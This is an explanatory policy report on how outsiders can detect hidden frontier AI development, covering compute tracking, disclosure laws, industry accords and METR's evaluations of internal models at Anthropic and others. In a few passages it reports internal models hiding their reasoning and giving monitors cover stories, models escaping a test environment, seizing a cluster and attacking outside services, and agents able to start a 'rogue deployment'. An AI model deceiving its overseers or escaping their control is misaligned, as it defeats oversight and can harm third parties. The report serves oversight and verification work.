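# Detecting Hidden Development of Dangerous AI: What Outsiders Can See, What They Can Infer About Intent, and How Soon

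## What makes an AI project covert, and what makes it dangerous?

Detecting hidden AI development means working out, from outside an organisation, whether it is building or keeping AI systems it has not disclosed. The problem arises mostly with frontier AI, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced current ones. Few organisations can build such models. Major powers increasingly treat them as a national security priority, and the leading companies keep their strongest systems in-house for a time before releasing them. Outsiders depend on what developers choose to report and on what other evidence outsiders can gather.

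Declared development is work whose existence and main features the developer has reported to the public or to an authority. Covert development is work that a developer deliberately hides from people who are entitled to know about it or are trying to find out. The developer may hide a whole project, the use of computers whose existence is well known, or a model's abilities. Whether the work is dangerous is a separate question.

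### Compute, models and dangerous capabilities

Compute is the computing power used for training, which creates or improves an AI model, and for inference, which runs a finished one, as when a chatbot answers a question. Engineers count compute in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Because chips differ in power, engineers often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total power. The compute behind frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

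*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls AI work large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. That much hardware needs buildings, electricity and cooling, so detection often starts with compute rather than algorithms or data, which anyone can copy onto a drive. Research is harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Showing that an idea still works at full scale takes far more hardware, so a project that stays tiny is hard to find but may make only limited progress.

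An internal model is one that its developer uses or tests but has not released. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers usually use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

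Some of the work these models do in-house is AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, which is well under way. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, with human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but Scher argues that it will need only compute once models can do the experts' work. A hidden project would then be harder to detect, because it would have fewer recruits for outsiders to notice and fewer staff who might reveal it.

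A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out large cyberattacks, or automating AI research faster than people can oversee it. A system has the ability even if no one ever uses it. Dangerous capabilities often can't be separated from useful ones. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them.

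### Four cases

Baker and colleagues took a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, and adapted it to AI. They sort AI activity by whether the developer has declared it and whether outsiders know of the computers it runs on. If we also count developers that keep quiet about what their models can do, there are four cases to tell apart.

The simplest case is an openly declared project. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has said it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher, a model that can advance the science of AI, by March 2028. That aim is public, but outsiders still have reason to check what a developer declares, because a declaration can be false or, as Baker and colleagues put it, "honest but non-compliant". A company might truthfully report training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hope that no one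 looks closely.

In other cases, outsiders know the company, and perhaps its buildings, but not what its best models can do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models appear in METR's findings only under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Sometimes the developer may not know everything a model can do either. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had at times hidden their reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them. A company with such models could make a sincere but incorrect declaration of what they can do.

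In the third case, a known data centre serves an undeclared use. The owner might declare that its chips run inference for customers when some of them are actually training a new model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect the hidden training in this situation, at least when the chips train in step with one another.

The last kind of covert project is one whose existence is unknown. Scher gives the hypothetical example of a state that is very good at secrecy and runs a "secret Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in data centres that appear on nobody's list. Observers can put questions to a known company, but they would first have to discover that a project like this exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this search for hidden capacity to be the first part of any verification scheme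 to fail as dangerous work comes to need less compute.

### Trade secrets and declared dangers

One organisation can fall under several of these cases at once. Anthropic published a report on the risks of its automated research and let METR examine the work behind it. But METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but called the material commercially sensitive and a possible roadmap for others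 to go faster.

That is an ordinary and plausible reason for secrecy, but a company with something to hide could give it too, so the redactions are weak evidence for or against wrongdoing. Secrecy between colleagues is similarly weak evidence. RAND, a research organisation, treats compartmentalisation (letting each employee see only what the job requires) as a core principle for protecting algorithmic insights from theft, so an engineer who cannot describe the whole of a project may simply work somewhere with good security. The definition of covert development covers concealment whatever the motive. It therefore includes some ordinary secrecy, since rivals and journalists are always trying to learn more than a company tells them.

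Openness also doesn't prove that a project is safe. Anthropic described its programme in a public report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Keeping a declared model off the market doesn't prove it is safe either. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models, and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

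### Capability, activity and intent

Arguments about a suspected project tend to mix up capability, activity and intent. Capability is whether the developer has a system with a dangerous ability or could soon build one. Activity is what the developer is doing with its chips, models and staff. Intent is why it builds or keeps the capability.

Each question needs its own evidence, and the usual mistake is to treat an answer to one as an answer to another. Finding a large data centre shows that its owner could train a powerful model, but Baker and colleagues warn of the "large leap" from there to knowing how the owner uses it. Inferring from a model's abilities how it was developed is also unreliable. Suppose a treaty bans research into better AI, and inspectors then measure an unexplained jump in a model's abilities. Someone may have broken the ban, but researchers cannot yet predict well how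 much ability a given amount of compute, data and research will produce, so Scher treats such a jump as grounds for an investigation, not as definitive evidence.

Intent is even harder to observe, and observers have to infer it from words, conduct and spending. A team that trains a model to break into computer networks might be preparing an attack or testing its own country's defences, and the work could look identical for much of the project. It may also be unclear whose intent matters. Baker and colleagues point out that when a violation takes place on rented computers, the fault may lie with the cloud provider or the customer, and a government may or may not be behind a company's breach of an international rule.

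How much a developer's intent matters depends on the harm in question. Good intentions offer little protection against accidents, such as a model slipping out of its developer's control, so an observer worried about accidents can mostly ignore intent. But a state deciding whether a rival is preparing to attack it has to judge the rival's intent.

### Who is looking, and what they can reach

The public, including journalists and independent researchers, can see announcements, released products, building permits, satellite pictures and leaks. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the facilities for only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. It is much harder to learn from public sources what the chips are computing. Trying out a company's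 products does not help much because, as Baker and colleagues note, this cannot reveal uses that never reach the public, from disinformation farms to unsafe research.

A regulator can demand information, but only from projects it knows about. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all cover the risks of internal models. Maheshwari and colleagues read all three as requiring plans for managing internal use and reports on the risks that remain. Developers write these reports themselves, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

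Evaluators invited in by a company can see more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw step-by-step reasoning the models write as they work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR saw internal data and interviewed employees in its later study of Anthropic, and that it takes no payment for its work. But the company decides whether to invite evaluators, and it may keep a veto over what they publish. METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers can at least judge how much is missing.

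A rival state can investigate without permission or a law granting it access, using spies, intercepted communications, hacking and financial records. Of the four observers, it has by far the best chance of detecting a project whose existence is unknown, though that chance may still be poor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that secret internal systems are harder to monitor than systems that customers use. Scher thinks AI research is harder to spot than past covert weapons programmes because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint. Intelligence is also difficult for third parties to verify, so a state might learn the truth but fail to convince others.

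Employees can inform any of these observers, and Mills's account of unreleased models shows how much the public may owe to them.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Observers will seldom get proof. They will get evidence such as a strange power reading, a nervous interview or a gap in the records, and will need to decide how much weight to give it. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless for judging the hypothesis, and secrecy has a ratio close to 1. If, hypothetically, 99% of guilty developers and 95% of innocent ones redacted their reports, the ratio would be 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04.

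Even a high ratio can mislead when guilt is rare, a difficulty known as the base-rate problem. The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real test. Suppose that 1 suspect in 100 is guilty of hidden development, and that a test catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent. Among 10,000 suspects the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
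| Guilty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flagged suspects, 80 are guilty, which is about 14%. The test is quite a good one, with a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, but the innocent are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. The same sum is quicker in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

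Here the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at 16 to 99, which is again about 14%.

The chance that a flagged suspect is guilty depends heavily on the starting odds. If 1 suspect in 10 were guilty, the same flag would mean a 64% chance of guilt; if 1 in 1,000 were, it would mean less than 2%. Nobody knows the true rate for hidden AI projects, so two analysts can agree about every reading from a data centre and still disagree about whether a hidden project is running there.

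A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. An independent flag with a ratio of 16 would raise the 14% to about 72%. A second sensor that the same harmless workload can fool would add much less. This is one reason Baker and colleagues want several largely independent layers of checks, some built on hardware and others on people.

A 14% chance of guilt is far too low to justify sanctions, but it is fourteen times the observer's initial estimate and warrants a closer look. Scher similarly argues that even a weak signal from a polygraph can prompt further investigation, though scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest responses that escalate gradually, from a request for clarification and a focused investigation to more intrusive checks, and only later to a temporary pause of the suspect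 computers or partial penalties.

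## What must AI companies declare, and who checks it?

Outsiders usually begin with what a developer reports about itself. These declarations take little effort to read, and outsiders can compare them with the results of later tests and inspections. A developer that lies in one may face a fine. As of December 2026, the law requires some declarations, and others are voluntary.

### The documents

A safety framework is a company's standing plan for managing severe risks. It sets capability thresholds, levels of ability (such as giving expert help to someone making a biological weapon) at which the company promises extra precautions. Companies publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, test results and known risks. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) notes that system cards have spread among frontier companies since 2019, and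 compares them to the information that some states volunteer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) beyond what their agreements require.

A company notifies a regulator that it has, or will soon have, a very large model. It files an incident report to tell an authority that something has gone wrong. In a risk report, it makes a longer argument about how dangerous its models are, including those it uses only in-house.

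| Declaration | Who writes it | Who may see the full version | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Anyone, apart from redactions | California: up to $1 million per violation |
| System card | The developer | Anyone, apart from redactions | California: the same, if it misleads about catastrophic risk |
| Risk report | The developer, sometimes with an outside review | Staff and any evaluators the developer admits | California: the same, if it misleads about catastrophic risk |
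| Incident report | The developer; in California, members of the public can also file one | State officials | California: the same, if it misleads about catastrophic risk |
| Notice to a regulator | The developer | The regulator | EU: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50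 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can meet this requirement by including the information in a system card (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

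The rules for internal models are looser. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether to use a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that such a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections or state testing of the model, so the state learns about internal risks only through the company's summary of its own assessment.

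Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

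SB 53's reporting rules could leave out serious incidents. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. If nobody was hurt, then on a plain reading of the law the incident would be reportable mainly under the clause on deception, and lawyers could argue about whether the models had deceived anyone.

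SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law classes as large. Smaller frontier developers are also covered by the ban on false statements, but the penalty doesn't apply to them. To prove that a statement was false, the Attorney General would probably need evidence from inside the company, and SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations.

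SB 53 lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore still find the original. The law does not count lawful federal government activity as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A secret project run for the federal government could therefore fall largely outside the law.

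Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a developer has crossed the 10^26 threshold, since they rarely see how much compute a training run used. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

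### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large frontier developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

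Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. Until 2028, a company can comply with all three state laws without anyone from outside having examined its models.

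The European Union's AI Act places more emphasis on early notification. Under Articles 51 and 52, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before the model is finished and may be the earliest warning that any of these laws provides. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider for supplying misleading information. But the Act defines a provider partly by whether it places a model on the market, so a developer that keeps its model in-house or stays out of Europe may never have to notify anyone.

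Outsiders learn little about AI research automation from any of this. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find that developers are not required to disclose the vast majority of the relevant information, such as how much of their own research AI now does. Two bills in Congress would partly change that. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on the risks of internal models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. Fist and colleagues support legal duties to disclose how companies manage these risks, but would leave publication of the underlying science voluntary.

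### The promises of autumn 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its short text. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have everyone report to an independent board committee.

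Monitoring during training is useful because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments includes telling the public or a regulator what the auditor found. The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece critical of the big developers, argues that every frontier lab already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the companies had to change little in order to sign, and outsiders learned little from their signing.

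The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers and leaves the text open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the company Sakana AI. The Dutch copy also adds "verification" to the areas that urgently need results, but sets out no procedure for it.

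Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' "capabilities, limitations, and known risks" and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Their commitment to outside evaluation is weaker, applying only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration is not binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord.

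Anthropic has gone further on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). These "embedded" evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. They can observe a model during training and talk to the people building it instead of waiting for a finished report. The consultancy Accenture was the first partner, and each firm expects to spend at least $1 billion on this over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

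Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced more specific terms for METR on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff have desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They don't get customer data or legally privileged communications, and they don't routinely see the models' architecture, because Anthropic worries about leaks to other companies the evaluators may work with. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may insist on redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. It will matter a lot how narrow those categories are in practice, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence from the October study of its research.

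People also disagree about whether the evaluators are independent enough. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it wants pooled or government funding in the long run. METR takes no such payment, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, point to its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier companies and no payment that depends on their findings. An ordinary fee would meet the payment condition. It is a harder problem that Anthropic chose both evaluators and that no other company is required to admit any.

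### A declaration put to the test

METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows what a careful outside reader can catch. In a section on automated research and development, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Anthropic gave METR the report and some non-public material, and METR's review came out in May.

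One piece of evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR concluded that the cited results provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was too small. In a hypothetical example, a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model can do their job, and all 20 say no. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still think it can.

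METR also criticised the survey's questions for their framing and coarseness, which a larger sample would not have fixed. METR's earlier research had found that people answering similar surveys often judge badly, so even a unanimous staff could be wrong. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". That may well have been an innocent mistake, but a single answer matters in a small survey, and someone reading only the published summary could not have spotted it.

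METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's argument itself, which concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. A model that falls well short of that might still speed up AI research substantially, which could also lead to catastrophe. A company could truthfully report that its models can't replace its researchers even while its progress is accelerating fast enough to worry outsiders. METR recommended a bigger survey with finer-grained answers, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier signs of acceleration.

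METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of them. So the declaration was probably true, but Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. This matters to outsiders because a company could make an equally weak case for a false conclusion.

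Some of the evidence needed to support the conclusion existed only because Anthropic had released the model. For an internal model, the absence of public reports would be almost no evidence, because the public could not have tried it. The review also didn't appear until May, after customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months. Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response to METR's criticisms, but no law had required it to seek the review.

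### Which cases declarations can expose

Declarations are most useful for projects that a developer reports openly. Outsiders can look for errors and gaps in the developer's argument, as METR did, and compare one year's framework with the next. If the developer breaks a published promise, outsiders can use the document as evidence against the developer.

Disclosure rules are less reliable when a known company hides what its models can do. The confidential summaries that California receives might reveal a problem the company has recognised, but a company can deliberately understate a model's abilities consistently across its framework, system card and reports to the state. Embedded evaluators have a better chance of noticing this, because they can compare the paperwork with what staff say and what happens during training. If a company sincerely misjudged its own model, the good-faith exemption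 in SB 53 would probably protect it.

Undeclared use of a known data centre is harder still to detect. None of the duties described here requires a company to account for what its chips are doing from day to day. Krawec considers an AI version of the itemised inventories that nuclear facilities submit, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand such inventories. She attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing states' declarations with inspectors' findings and open sources. Outsiders checking an AI company have plenty of the company's own statements and some open sources, but very little from inspections.

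Declarations can't directly reveal a project that outsiders don't know exists. A developer hiding a project files nothing, but neither do the many organisations that have no such project, so a missing declaration is almost no evidence either way. A duty to declare can still help if someone finds the project by other means. Where the duty clearly applies, investigators would only have to show that the developer failed to declare the work, which is much easier than proving what it was for.

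## How far can a company's unreleased models run ahead of what the public sees?

Companies usually build and use a model before describing it to anyone, so their declarations tend to lag behind their work. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their overseers, examined this gap in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only inside the organisation that developed it. They expected companies to use their most advanced systems in-house first, and perhaps to keep some there permanently.

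### Why companies hold models back

Most of the reasons for holding back a model are ordinary. Safety testing takes time. The largest models are expensive to run, and chips that serve customers aren't available to the company's researchers. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help attackers if it came out before defenders had fixed those flaws. A company may also want to keep rivals from using a strong model and studying its answers.

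Stix and colleagues focus on competition. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do part of their job may be worth more to the company when used internally than when sold. Better models speed up research, which in turn produces better models. The leading company can then extend its lead, which gives it a reason to release less and disclose less about what it has.

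Internal use matters most when the models do AI research. Using an unreleased model to answer email makes a company slightly more efficient, but using it to improve training methods brings the next model sooner, and the gap between what the company has and what it sells can widen without any change visible to outsiders. Internal use has grown quickly. In 2025, Stix and colleagues cited Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. By mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems.

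METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it, so testing it shortly before release comes too late to manage the risk adequately. Stix and colleagues add that an internal system may have fewer safeguards than the version customers get, though they knew of no public evidence either way.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview in-house for weeks before giving it to selected partners in April 2026, instead of releasing it to everyone. The model stood out from the earlier trend. In one recurring internal test, each new model has to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, Tom's Hardware reports, and Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast.

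Outsiders had trouble working out what such figures meant for the pace of research. Anthropic had also claimed a fourfold productivity gain from the model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered one straightforward reading of that claim, that AI help was worth as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. It judged this very unlikely. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain.

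Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research to the same number, assuming that a line of code was still worth as much as before 2025. All the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about the value of a line of code, and it falls if AI-written code is wordier or worse than human code.

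Independent tests hadn't settled the matter either. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. To do this, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had already solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Researchers could see that it was better than its predecessors but not by how much, so they couldn't tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

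### Four companies, by invitation

Meanwhile, METR had begun to examine internal models directly. Its first Frontier Risk Report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, a period that ended before even Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI in-house and how fast they were progressing.

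METR investigated whether the companies' own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' defences. It expected that to change substantially within months. Customers trying out the released products would have had little chance of noticing the danger, because it comes from how companies use models internally.

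METR acknowledges that the terms of the exercise were generous to the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so a reader can't tell whether a company missing from the list of participants refused to take part or left halfway through. Participants could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, though they had no right to approve the report itself. METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

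METR also wrote that it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These concessions may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part, but they leave readers with little idea of whose internal models were furthest ahead.

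### How a capability index works

To measure whether progress is speeding up, researchers need a scale that lasts for years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that benchmarks (standard tests of AI abilities) usually don't last that long, because models soon get nearly everything right and researchers switch to harder tests whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

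A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. The general method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a number for its ability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, and a computer finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores. A typical formula is:

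expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, s measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as the sets used for different models overlap enough to link them.

On a benchmark where s is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 2 units better should score about 88%, and one 4 units better about 98%. Each 2-unit improvement is the same size on the index, but the first adds about 38 percentage points to the score and the second only about 10. Someone watching the raw scores might wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

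An index still has the limits of its benchmarks. The AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. A company could also tune its models, deliberately or not, to the tests in its own index.

In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas uses made-up numbers to explain what a change of pace means. If an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the rate of progress has doubled, but this doesn't mean the models are twice as good.

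But a single year of data can mislead. Suppose half of those 30 points came in one jump, when the company trained an unusually large model. The rate may have doubled, or the company may have had a one-off gain of 15 points on top of its usual 15. The next six months would help show which happened, because the index should gain another 15 points at the doubled rate and only 7.5 at the old one.

The argument about Anthropic was similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, was sceptical that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but he accepts that the public models could validly be read that way. The data that made this reading hard to defend came from models that only Anthropic had.

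### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Its team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw the index scores of unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which had a broad scope but excluded particularly sensitive topics.

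Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. Two of its researchers met often with METR's team, collected data and commented on the analysis. METR believed they were the best-informed people at the company on measuring the acceleration. METR could hardly have done the work without such help, but it meant that the company under study supplied the evidence and helped interpret it.

Three of the unreleased models finished training in July, August–September and September–October, The Indian Express reports. Including the newest models, METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about 23 months (18 to 34 across the interval). Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because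 METR had data from newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate its later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the estimate from Anthropic's models alone could be more reliable.

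After weighing the index alongside its other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and some disagreement remained within the team. METR had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress had depended on ever more compute. That scepticism makes the conclusion somewhat more credible.

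METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI's help with research, though it called this estimate very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

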